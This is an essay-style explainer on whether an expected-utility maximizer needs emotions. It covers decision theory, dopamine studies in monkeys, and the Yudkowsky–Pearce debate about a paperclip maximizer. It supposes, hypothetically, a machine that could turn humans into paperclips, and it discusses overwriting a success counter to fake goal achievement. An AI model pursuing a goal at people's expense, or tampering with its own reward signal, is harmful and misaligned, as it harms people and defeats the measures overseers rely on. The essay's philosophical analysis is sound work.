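# Whether an expected-utility maximizer needs emotions

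## Utility, pleasure, reward and emotion: what the terms mean

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that scores every possible outcome of its actions, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Economists and philosophers have long used this as a model of rational choice, and some writers on artificial intelligence use it to model how a very capable machine would behave. The definition does not include pleasure, fear, boredom or hope, but humans seem to depend on such states, which raises the question of whether a maximizer would need anything like them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argues that it would not, because beliefs about the consequences of its actions are enough. The main reply is that emotions could function as firmly held prior beliefs about which ways of acting succeed.

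The question is difficult partly because its terms have more than one meaning. "Utility" used to mean pleasure but mostly no longer does. Computer scientists use "reward" for a number, while neuroscientists often use it for something like a drink of juice. "Emotion" can refer to what a state does in an agent or to how it feels.

### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action $A$ as

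$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome, a number for how much the agent prefers it. The same entry has a worked case, in which a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
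| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella at home comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the walker minded getting wet less, the scores might be 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella would then be worth 4, and leaving it would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The outcomes would still be ranked in the same order, but the walker should now leave the umbrella at home.

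In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from an agent's preferences alone, using preferences about lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. If a sure trip to Bangkok seems to them exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 0.75.

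The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which this always works. There are four:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
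- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures.

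Many people violate the independence condition in choices like those the economist Maurice Allais compared. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function over the sums of money fits both choices. Whether the people or the condition is at fault is still disputed. Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

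The theorem also guarantees only that a utility function *fits* the agent's preferences, not that the agent contains or consults one. An unsigned comment on *Expected utility agent*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes this point about any rational agent: "it need not have any internal architecture resembling such a maximizer". A frightened animal could therefore count as a maximizer if its fears, appetites and habits happened to produce preferences that met the four conditions, and emotion would then be part of how it maximized. The dispute about emotion matters more for an agent that really does choose by predicting outcomes and comparing them, which is the kind of agent Yudkowsky's argument is about.

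### Utility and pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, used utility to mean the tendency of things to produce pleasure and prevent pain. Economists gradually came to use the word for the weight an outcome carries in a choice. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call Bentham's notion experienced utility and the modern one decision utility. They illustrate the difference with a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. Because he never remembers the shock, he has no preference between the toasters the next morning, so their decision utilities are equal even though their experienced utilities are very different.

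The gap also appears in people with ordinary memories. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 682 patients had a colonoscopy. For a random half of them, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination had finished. This was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. The patients who had the extra minute later judged the whole procedure less unpleasant than the others did. In other experiments in the series, people who were asked which of several episodes to repeat generally picked the one they remembered most favourably. Adding up their pleasures and pains would therefore predict some of their choices wrongly.

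These cases still concern the agent's own experience, but a utility function doesn't have to. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes the objects of desire to be possible states of the world, and gives the example of a soldier who knowingly accepts a painful death to save her comrades. She will never perceive the outcome she ranks highest. A hedonist can reply that she must want the good feeling of having done the right thing, or that she is mistaken about what is good for her. Either may be true of some soldiers, but that would be a discovery about human psychology and would not follow from the meaning of "utility".

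A utility function can score states of the world outside the agent's mind, even though the agent evaluates them in its mind. The soldier thinks about her comrades when she decides, but she ranks outcomes by whether they survive. A more tempting argument for tying utility to experience is that an agent can only evaluate what it has in mind, so its utility function can only score states of its own mind. This confuses where the agent evaluates with what it evaluates.

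A utility function can still include pleasure. If an agent wants to be happy, its own happiness is one of the outcomes it scores. The textbook also counts bodily cravings, terror and love among the sources of a person's utility because, on its account, utility summarizes whatever moves the person to act. A human being's utility may therefore reflect a good deal of emotion, though an agent built differently could have other sources of utility. In any case, wanting happiness as a goal is different from needing it in order to pursue goals.

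### Reward and value: a monkey choosing juice

Two terms from machine learning are easy to mistake for utility. A reward is a signal that changes what a learning system tends to do. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation, before the final outcome is known.

In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014), two monkeys chose between a sure amount of juice and an even gamble between two amounts. On one day, a monkey valued 0.76 ml for certain as much as an even chance of 0.1 ml or 1.2 ml, although the gamble averaged only 0.65 ml. If 0.1 ml has utility 0 and 1.2 ml has utility 1, then 0.76 ml has utility 0.5. The experimenters then used 0.76 ml as an outcome in new gambles and found the sure amounts that the monkey valued equally, which gave them more points on a curve of utility against juice. The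 curve steepened over small amounts, where the monkeys liked risk, and flattened over large ones, where they avoided it. Because it was derived entirely from choices, the curve is a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

The reward is the juice when it arrives, or more exactly the effect its arrival has on later behaviour. The value function forecasts reward before it arrives. In a second task, the monkey looked at a spot on a screen, which led to 0.65 ml of juice on average, and then saw one of three cues. When the cue signalled an even gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml, the monkey's dopamine neurons, brain cells that respond when prospects turn out better than predicted, fired more strongly. They fired less when the cue signalled a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml. Both responses came before any juice arrived and reflected a change in the forecast.

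The better prize in each gamble was 0.15 ml more juice than the gamble's average. The three pleasant surprises were therefore the same size in millilitres, yet the neurons responded to the juice far more strongly in the middle gamble, between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, where the monkey's utility curve was steepest. The dopamine signal is still not utility itself, because it depends on the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it predicted. As Schultz (2024) explains in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, the same reward produces a positive error after a small prediction and a negative one after a large prediction. The utility of 0.8 ml does not change with the prediction in this way. The match with the utility curve was also clear only for pleasant surprises; for disappointments it did not reach significance across the recorded neurons.

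Suppose, going beyond the experiment, that the monkey would give up some juice so that its infant could feed in a room the monkey will never enter. A utility function can rank that outcome high, even though the infant's meal gives the monkey no reward and teaches it nothing. Utility and reward coincide only in the special case where engineers choose to define a machine's utility as the total reward it will collect. The machine's value function then estimates its expected utility.

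Monkeys' choices fit the theorem only loosely. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, found that monkeys' choices meet the continuity condition. They meet the independence condition less well. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, gave three monkeys juice versions of Allais's problem over thousands of trials. Outright reversals of preference were fairly rare, but the strength of preference shifted about as much as it does in people. A model in which the animals misweigh probabilities explained the choices better than expected utility did.

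### What an emotion does and how it feels

Psychologists use "affect" as a general word for states such as pleasure, pain, fear and curiosity. One can describe these states by their functions. Kahneman and colleagues treat pain as a "stop" signal, which interrupts something harmful such as putting weight on a wounded foot, and pleasure as a "go" signal, which keeps an organism doing something useful such as eating energy-rich food. The signals vary with need, so salt tastes better to an animal that is short of sodium. Memories of pleasure and distress serve a separate function by determining whether the animal approaches or avoids a similar situation next time. An engineer could specify all these functions for a robot without mentioning subjective experience.

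The other half of the matter is felt experience, or what a state is like for the one who has it. Every morning the shock hurts the man with the toasters, and the pain makes him snatch his hand away. It doesn't affect his choice the next day, because he can't remember it. A feeling can evidently be present without one of its usual functions.

Whether an agent needs emotions is at least two questions. The first is whether an agent with states that interrupt, reinforce or bias its choices reaches its goals better than an agent without them. Mathematics and experiments can help answer that. The second is whether there must be something it is like to be the agent, and whether that felt experience would make any difference to what the agent does. If a robot needed an alarm signal to protect its foot, this would imply a need to feel pain only if the signal's function brings the feeling with it,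 and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

The functional question can also become trivial. If any internal state that steers choice counts as an emotion, then a maximizer's estimates of expected utility are emotions, and the answer is yes by definition. The question is worth asking only if "emotion" means something more specific. One candidate is a pleasure-pain architecture, a mind in which good and bad feelings are the common signal for both learning and choice. Another is an inborn reaction, such as freezing at a sign of danger, that starts before the agent has compared its options. "Need" is also ambiguous, since an agent might function without emotions but do better with them.

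### Optimization power

"Doing better" calls for a yardstick. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes one that starts from the agent's ranking of possible outcomes. Take the outcome the agent achieved, count all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total number. The result is the chance that a random draw would have done as well. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

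$$\text{bits} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{all possible outcomes}}{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}\right)$$

An outcome as good as the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. When some outcomes are more likely than others, one adds up their probabilities instead of counting them, so the result depends on the probabilities one starts with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several such measures, uses as its baseline what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

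This measure depends only on the order of the outcomes. The two versions of the umbrella problem recommend opposite choices but rank the three outcomes identically, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a switch with two positions decides whether the world survives, and forcing it into the right position counts as a single bit. When applied to a single result, the measure also counts luck, so Yudkowsky also suggests scoring a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans.

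The mechanism that produced the outcome does not affect the score. One reader objected that climbing a single hill looks like a lesser feat than finding the highest of many peaks, even when both summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky answered that difficulty depends on who is searching and how, and that the measure is not meant to capture it. Another reader correctly complained that the measure leaves out the number of attempts. A thousand blind tries and one good calculation score the same if they reach the same outcome. An animal that freezes out of fear and a planner that calculates that it should keep still also score the same if both escape the predator. To find out whether fear adds optimization power, one has to compare agents with and without it while holding the goals and the baseline fixed.

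## The argument that beliefs about consequences are enough

### The paperclip maximizer

Yudkowsky made this argument briefly in 2013, in a comment under the *Decision Theory FAQ* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He was replying to David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. They were discussing a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Pearce tried to use human psychology to explain how paperclips could come to matter so much to anything. He suggested that someone could put electrodes in a person's reward and punishment centres, condition and indoctrinate the person, and perhaps promise them virgins in the afterlife, which would produce a fanatic to whom paperclips felt wonderful.

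Yudkowsky answered that the machine has only a model of which actions lead to which states of the world, and a rule that picks the action with the highest expected number of paperclips. It builds the model by giving simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability and adjusting the probabilities as evidence comes in. It applies the same rule when deciding whether to change its own program. On this account, the machine has no pleasure or pain. It could predict exactly how much a human wants to be happy, and use that prediction, without being happy itself.

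A later comment by Yudkowsky breaks the machine's abilities down into questions of fact. The machine must predict how many paperclips a given action would lead to and find plans that would lead to unusually many. It must also work out which possible minds would be good at these tasks, since it may build one. Anyone who connected the answers to a motor output would then have a paperclip maximizer. A correct answer to "Which plan leads to the most paperclips?" doesn't depend on liking paperclips. But the argument assumes that a machine can get good answers without feelings. If machines could learn to predict and plan well only with something like curiosity or fear, a paperclip maximizer would need it too. Pearce made a different objection, that a mind that fully understood pleasure and pain could not remain unmoved by them.

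Yudkowsky added that the machine is an expected paperclip maximizer, not an expected utility maximizer. By the usual definition it is both, and Yudkowsky's own entry *Paperclip maximizer*, in an online reference work, gives it a utility function that multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts. The remark makes more sense as a warning against treating utility as the machine's goal. Pearce had called it irrational to arbitrarily favour a weak preference over a strong one, but whether the machine's goal is arbitrary does not affect its choices, because it ranks outcomes only by paperclips.

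Suppose the machine keeps a count of paperclips in its memory and discovers that it could overwrite the count with an enormous number. Its model predicts that this would change the number in memory but make no more paperclips, so the plan gains nothing. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, answered the claim that whatever registers success must become a mind's real goal. If a counter could replace paperclips as the goal, the mind's belief about the counter could then replace the counter, and so on without end. This defence works for a machine whose goal refers to paperclips in the world, but a machine built to raise the count would gain by overwriting it.

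### Predicting consequences and being reinforced

Yudkowsky argued that the machine has no pleasure or pain because it is a consequentialist agent and not a policy-reinforcement agent. "Consequentialist" here means that the agent picks actions by predicting their outcomes, whatever outcomes it prefers, and does not refer to the moral theory of that name. Yudkowsky told the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib in 2016 that this kind of reasoning can find the means to any freely chosen end. In a policy-reinforcement agent, reward and punishment strengthen or weaken tendencies to act. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses it more often, without needing to know how the lever works.

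The two kinds of agent behave differently when news arrives before any reward or punishment. Suppose a purchasing machine has ordered wire from one supplier a hundred times with good results, and then receives a report that the supplier's factory has burned down. If it is a consequentialist agent, it predicts that no wire will come and orders elsewhere. If it learns only by reinforcement, the report does not weaken its strong tendency to order from the old supplier, which fades only after several orders fail.

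If pleasure and pain are reinforcement signals, an agent that doesn't learn by reinforcement doesn't need them for learning. But pain also signals an agent to stop what it is doing, and an agent that plans by predicting consequences might still need that signal.

In 2001 Yudkowsky described these functions and argued that deliberate reasoning could perform them instead. A robot that slips on a banana peel can trace the fall to a moment of distraction, then give more weight to the heuristics that favored looking at the floor. If it breaks a toe, it can infer that further stress would worsen the break and make it harder to cross other rooms later. It then avoids stressing the toe until someone repairs it. The robot in this example feels no pain, but it still needs a way to detect the damage, and it has to think of the toe before taking the next step.

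### Learning from failure without pain

Yudkowsky gave an example in 2001 to argue that a machine can avoid repeating its mistakes without feeling pain. The machine's goal is to make a loud noise. During a thunderstorm, it detects through its camera and microphone that flashes of light come before loud noises. It can make its own flash by lighting up a monitor. It assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noise, and expects a flash to work 95% of the time if the hypothesis is true. A noise has a utility of 100, and making a flash has a utility of −1. Ignoring the small chance of real lightning at the same moment, the expected utility from the noise is 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76. This outweighs the 1 lost by making the flash, so the machine tries it.

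No noise follows the first flash. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the hypothesis is true in 80, of which 4 end in silence, and false in 20, all of which end in silence. The probability the machine assigns to the hypothesis therefore falls to 4 in 24, or about 17%. A second flash is still worth trying, with an expected payoff of about 16. When that fails too, the probability falls to about 1% and the expected payoff to 0.94, which is too low to justify a third flash. The machine therefore stops after two failures without anything resembling frustration.

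Yudkowsky contrasts this machine with one in which desirability spreads by association. After seeing flashes together with thunder, the second machine would come to value flashes and keep lighting up the monitor even when no thunder followed. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary reinforcement learner would also stop taking an action that carried a penalty and never produced a reward. The example shows that a machine can abandon a failing action without pain, but not that pain would be a poor way to make it do so.

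Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares returned to the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their imaginary machine wants about 200 different strange things, including an inhuman kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly, a taste left over from its training. It combines these wants into one score and chooses the action it expects to score best. When an action scores worse than expected, the machine changes its predictions about which actions lead to high scores and plans accordingly. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a single simple goal like making paperclips.

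Like pleasure, the score lets very different things be compared on a single scale. In a pleasure-pain architecture, though, the same signal also drives learning. The machine with 200 wants learns from the gap between what it predicted and what happened, and an outcome that is better than expected corrects its beliefs in the same way as one that is worse. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the machine as one way a nonhuman mind could work, not as a prediction about the first superintelligence. They acknowledge that developers now use reinforcement to train language models that reason at length. They doubt that this produces a central signal like pleasure and pain, but they give no experimental evidence.

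Supporters of this argument cite a real example, Stockfish, a chess program that is neither happy nor sad and plays better than the best humans. Its designers never needed to give it anything like the thrill of winning. But chess suits the argument unusually well, because Stockfish has the complete rules and the full position, and its opponent can respond only to its moves. It cannot search every line to the end of the game, so it uses a value function to judge the positions where its search stops. One could compare that quick judgement to a player's feeling that a position is bad, but it applies only to chess positions, and Stockfish has no general sense of things going well. Stockfish is good evidence that a machine can be very strong in one domain without pleasure or pain, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has to discover the rules as it goes.

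Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that pleasure and pain are not among the basic terms in theories of prediction and planning. Similarly, *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a short online post, observes that no theorem of probability requires an agent to feel sad when its expected utility falls. The post also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no such theorem requires anyone to be ice-cold.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest why animals feel pain even if minds can work without it. In their account, pain began as a reflex like a thermostat, which pulled a limb away from something harmful, perhaps without any signal passing through a brain. As behaviour became more complicated, evolution assembled a central signal meaning "Don't Do That Again" and connected it to the body's sensors. Prediction came later, so a person who thinks of repeating a painful action now expects a bad outcome, and the expectation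 makes the action itself feel bad. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that evolution would keep such a system because replacing it with deliberate feedback would have taken many mutations at once, and the older system was already in place by the time human reasoning appeared.

The paper presents this account as a sketch that may be old-fashioned. It describes human intelligence as layered over a mammalian brain, which is layered over a reptilian one, a picture that most comparative neuroscientists now reject. The argument doesn't need the layers, only that pain is older than planning. But a reflex that began before planning could still be useful to a planner. The history explains why animals would have pain even if a better design were possible, but whether one is possible depends on what pain contributes to an agent that can also plan.

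### The no-gain argument

A LessWrong user called Tenek made a simple version of this argument in 2010, in the comments under *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism*. Another user, posing as a paperclip maximizer, did not want to lose its emotions. Tenek replied that weighing emotions alongside paperclips would change its choices only when it accepted fewer paperclips for a better feeling. This is correct if an emotion is a second goal that competes with paperclips, but it does not cover an emotion that helps the agent get more paperclips, for example by warning it of a danger.

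A more general version can also cover that case. Yudkowsky's statements are informal, and the following is a formal reconstruction of them. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and Π is the set of policies open to the agent.

1. Affect changes outcomes only by changing what the agent does. The results of having affect are therefore the results of some policy, π_affect.
2. An agent without affect could follow the same policy, so π_affect is in Π.
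3. The maximizer follows π*, the policy in Π with the highest expected utility by its own beliefs.
4. The highest value in a set is at least as high as any other value in it, so

$$EU(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} EU(\pi) \;\geq\; EU(\pi_{\text{affect}})$$

An animal that freezes out of fear follows a rule such as "keep still under a hawk's shadow", and a machine could follow the same rule without fear. If running is better when a burrow is close, the machine could follow a rule with that exception, which a frightened animal might be unable to do. At best, affect leads to a policy as good as the maximizer's.

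The argument depends on four conditions:

- Finding the best policy costs the agent nothing.
- The agent's beliefs already contain whatever affect would have told it.
- Others react to what the agent does and not to how it decides.
- The agent's utility does not depend on its own feelings.

Search takes time for any physical agent, so a rougher method that leaves time to act can beat a perfect one. In 2001 Yudkowsky conceded that, because thinking time is limited, designers would have to make the neat mathematical picture considerably more complicated to get a working mind. According to the survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), Sorg and colleagues found in 2010 that a learner with limited reasoning can do better when it pursues a reward other than the true one.

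The condition on beliefs matters because some feelings provide information. A person who touches a hot stove in the dark learns from the pain that the stove is hot. A machine can detect the heat with a sensor instead, but a machine with neither pain nor a sensor cannot follow the rule "let go when the stove is hot", because it cannot detect when the rule applies. Inborn fears are a harder case, since they may reflect dangers that the animal itself has never met.

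In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives examples that bear on the other two conditions. He argues that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goals, because it will then continue to work towards them. But if potential partners can inspect its goals and would not otherwise trust it, the agent may gain by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting them check that it has done so. An emotion that others could see might win their trust in the same way, even before the agent had acted on it. In another of his examples, an agent has a final goal about its own mind, such as becoming compassionate. If the agent wants to feel compassion, no policy that leaves out the feeling will fully satisfy that goal.

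Similarly, Bostrom notes that in standard models, free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's best decision, because the agent can always ignore it. This result fails if the agent values knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, or if other agents can see into its mind. A feeling that the agent could consult and then disregard would work like a sensor, so having it for free could not hurt, but a feeling that overrules the agent's estimates can make its choices worse.

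### A choice between two suppliers

Suppose a machine whose goal is to get paperclips places its orders one at a time. Supplier A delivers either 1,000 clips or nothing, and supplier B always delivers 800. The machine's belief about A's reliability is a Beta(9,1) probability distribution, which here is equivalent to a record of nine successful deliveries and one failure. It estimates A's chance of delivering as successes divided by total orders, or 9/10, and each new failure adds one to the failure count.

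Now give a second machine the same beliefs and a "pain" signal, which takes 150 off A's score once A has failed it.

| New failures by A | Chance that A delivers | Expected clips from A | A's score with pain | Clips from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/10 | 900 | 900 | 800 |
| 1 | 9/11 | 818 | 668 | 800 |
| 2 | 9/12 | 750 | 600 | 800 |

After one failure, both machines expect 818 clips from A and 800 from B. The machine without pain therefore stays with A and switches to B only after a second failure. Pain makes the other machine switch after the first failure, which lowers its expected output by 18 clips.

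A penalty of 10 would put A's score at 808 after one failure and 740 after two, and the machine would make the same choices as it would without pain. Pleasure can also make the machine's choices worse. If a fondness for A added 60 to A's score, the machine would keep ordering from A after two failures, which would lower the expected number of clips by 50.

These figures treat each order separately. If two orders remain after the first failure, the machine can order from A again, then stay with A for the last order if the clips arrive and switch to B if they don't. This plan has an expected yield of about 1,645 clips, compared with 1,600 from switching to B for good. The pain now reduces the expected yield by about 45 clips, because it also prevents the machine from learning more about A. With many orders ahead, even a third try at A could be worthwhile.

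A machine can also switch after one failure without any pain. Suppose it starts with the same 90% estimate but holds it less firmly, as if it had seen 3.6 successes and 0.4 failures. One more failure lowers the estimate to 3.6/5, or 72%, and A's expected yield to 720 clips, so the machine switches to B. The weaker prior belief produces the same choice as the pain did, and given this machine's beliefs, it is the right choice.

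### Whether the conclusion is trivial

The no-gain argument can look like a trick because it compares affect with the best available policy, which nothing can beat. One could prove in the same way that a perfect chess player gains nothing from studying openings, though human players do.

The conclusion is mathematically trivial, but it is useful because it shows what a defender of emotion has to argue. Someone who thinks that fear or pleasure would help a maximizer must say which of the four conditions fails and how the feeling makes up for that failure. Showing that emotions are useful to people isn't enough, because people don't meet all four conditions.

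Yudkowsky writes in his entry on the paperclip maximizer that the machine can be bounded without changing the key ideas. Once it has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it only has to prefer the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. This is a reasonable definition of the machine's goal, and a limited machine can meet it. But the definition leaves open which actions the machine evaluates and how long it spends on each. The no-gain argument therefore doesn't apply to this kind of bounded maximizer, because a state like fear could help by putting "leave now" at the top of the list of actions to evaluate, even if the machine made the final comparison entirely by expected paperclips.

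A machine with limits can be judged by a fairer standard. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian compare an agent's program with the other programs in its class, given a particular computing device and task environment. The best program still does at least as well as any in the class that uses affect. But it might now contain something like fear itself, if fear produces good behaviour on that device with little computation. Whether it does depends on the device and the task, so one has to check each case.

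Another worry is that the maximizer's policy is best by its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose supplier A in fact delivers only half the time. After one failure, the machine without pain orders from A again and gets 500 clips on average, while the machine with pain orders from B and gets 800. Pain therefore gains 300 clips on average on that order. After the failure, the machine without pain saw about a 38% chance that A's true reliability was below 80%, the level below which B is the better choice.

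If the machine dealt with many suppliers whose reliability varied as its beliefs describe, pain would still make it lose 18 clips on average each time it faced this choice. Pain would help overall only if suppliers that fail once tend to be considerably worse than the machine believes. The penalty would then carry information that the beliefs lack, so the condition on beliefs would not be met. A designer who knew about such suppliers could put the information into the machine's beliefs and leave out the pain. Animals evolved without such a designer, and their fears may contain knowledge about past dangers that they have no other way to get. That knowledge can also go out of date. If suppliers later became as reliable as the machine believes, an inherited penalty of 150 would make it lose clips again, and it would have trouble discovering the change because it would stop ordering from A after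 one failure.

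## Whether wanting something requires feeling something

### Pearce's argument from agony

Pearce thought that a paperclip maximizer could not be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, and also indifferent to suffering. His argument, in the comments under the *Decision Theory FAQ*, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence understands every basic feature of the world, including what agony feels like.
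2. Any mind that understands what agony feels like wants it to stop.
3. A superintelligence therefore cannot know about agony and still care only about paperclips.

He compared the machine to an inventor working on a perpetual motion machine, who would stop once they understood the second law of thermodynamics. The comparison is weak because the inventor would learn that the project will fail, whereas a machine that learned what agony feels like would not learn that its plan will produce fewer paperclips.

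Yudkowsky rejected the second premise. In his view, understanding something means being able to predict it by narrowing down the states the world could be in. The machine could predict everything about Pearce's happiness, and even work out why Pearce would write papers about how hard happiness is to describe. It would lack only the circuits that turn such a feeling into motivation to act.

Yudkowsky also offered an explanation for why the premise seems obvious. People feel the pull of happiness but cannot see the machinery in their brains that produces it. When they imagine another mind that fully grasps happiness, they use their own brains, so the imagined mind feels the pull too. This explanation gives a reason to distrust the intuition behind the premise, though it doesn't prove the premise false. Yudkowsky added that someone who can't explain why happiness is so compelling should not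 be confident that every possible mind would find it so.

Another commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips has failed to understand their appeal. Yudkowsky made the same point at more length. If some machine feels love for paperclips, and knowing a feeling means obeying it, then Pearce either doesn't know what it is like to be that machine or has to make paperclips himself.

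Pearce accepted that humans would be partly ignorant in that case, and suggested that they could add the missing feeling to their brains, as they might add a bat's echolocation. But he doubted that a love of paperclips could exist apart from pleasure and pain, because he could not see how anything would matter without them. His position is therefore consistent, but he now assumes that pleasure and pain are the only source of value, which is most of what he was trying to show.

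### Ignorance of a real feature of the world

Pearce's other answer was that a machine without this kind of understanding is ignorant of something real, and so is not superintelligent. In a posting in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he argues that a mind can represent another's experience more or less faithfully. If electrodes in someone's brain made everything seem funny, even the sight of their own child drowning, the funniness would misrepresent what the child was going through. The paperclip maximizer, though, adds no false feeling, so at worst its representation of the child's experience is incomplete.

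The omission matters to the machine only if it makes the machine's predictions worse. Pearce concedes in the same collection that a "narrow" superintelligence could turn cows and humans into paperclips without insight into what they felt. There is therefore little disagreement about what the machine could do, and much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a mind that lacks this insight deserves to be called superintelligent.

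Some predictions may require the machine to recreate the feeling. One commenter argued that a sufficiently accurate model of a person in agony would itself be in agony, and so part of the machine would suffer. Another replied that a simpler model might give the same predictions without copying the process that produces pain. Even if the model did suffer, its suffering would not change the machine's behaviour unless the model had some control over the machine's plans or movements. A historian can reconstruct a fanatic's reasoning in detail without acting on it, and the machine could use its model in the same way.

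A machine could also want agony to stop without being willing to give up paperclips to stop it. A commenter who gives blood said that the needle hurts but that this is no reason not to donate. Similarly, a machine that wanted to end suffering but wanted paperclips much more would still mostly make paperclips. Pearce's position requires the desire to end agony to be stronger than any competing goal in every possible mind, and the only support he offered for that was how agony feels to humans and other animals.

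### Feelings look unnecessary in humans too

One commenter in the same discussion raised a stronger objection. He or she suspected that feelings of pleasure and pain come with any system that implements something like a utility function, whether or not anyone designed them in. Yudkowsky's defenders had said that a paperclip maximizer needs only a program that leads to the right behaviour, so nothing in it has to feel good or bad. The commenter replied that people feel pain even though natural selection, too, needed only brains that produced the right behaviour, and even though one could describe such a brain completely without mentioning that pain hurts.

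The objection shows that one can't infer the absence of feeling from a description that leaves feeling out, though it doesn't prove that the machine would feel anything. Yudkowsky's description of the paperclip maximizer includes a model of the world and a rule for choosing actions. A description of a human brain at the same level might include neurons and the strength of their connections, and it would leave out feeling for the same reason.

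In one of the weaker replies, a commenter joked that anyone who generalizes from evolved minds to designed ones should also expect humanoid robots to have toenails. But the objector was generalizing from the algorithms that human brains run, and toenails are not part of any algorithm. If a machine ran broadly similar algorithms, it would be hard to say why only the brain's version should feel like something. Another commenter noted that humans and computers are two known ways to process general information, and that two examples are too few to show what all minds must have. This is fair, but it gives both sides reason to be less confident.

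The most useful reply was to ask whether all the human processes that motivate behaviour feel like pleasure or pain. The objector thought that they probably all feel like *something*, but gave jealousy as an example that need not be either. The objector's first suggestion had therefore been too specific, and the other commenter concluded that a machine with a utility function might have feelings without pleasure or pain.

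The mathematics of utility supports this conclusion. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Subtracting 20 from every score in the umbrella problem would make them all negative, but the walker would still take the umbrella. Pleasure and pain, by contrast, seem to lie on either side of a neutral state. So even if a maximizer felt something as it compared its options, its utility function alone would not determine whether it was choosing among pleasures or pains.

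A learning signal is different, because a result can be better or worse than predicted. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, argues that learning requires information with a positive or negative direction, and that this direction and its felt quality are the same property. If so, training modern AI systems already produces experience on a large scale. The argument relies partly on evidence that evaluation and feeling occur together in several brain systems. But that evidence is equally consistent with their being two properties that are linked in the brain and could occur separately in another kind of learner. A thermostat also registers whether a room is too hot or too cold, and few people would conclude from this that it feels anything.

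### Wanting and liking in the brain

Neuroscientists have tested a related claim, that animals and people pursue things for the pleasure they bring. In the 1980s the leading theory was that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes how this theory made addiction hard to explain. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, but this isn't what happens.

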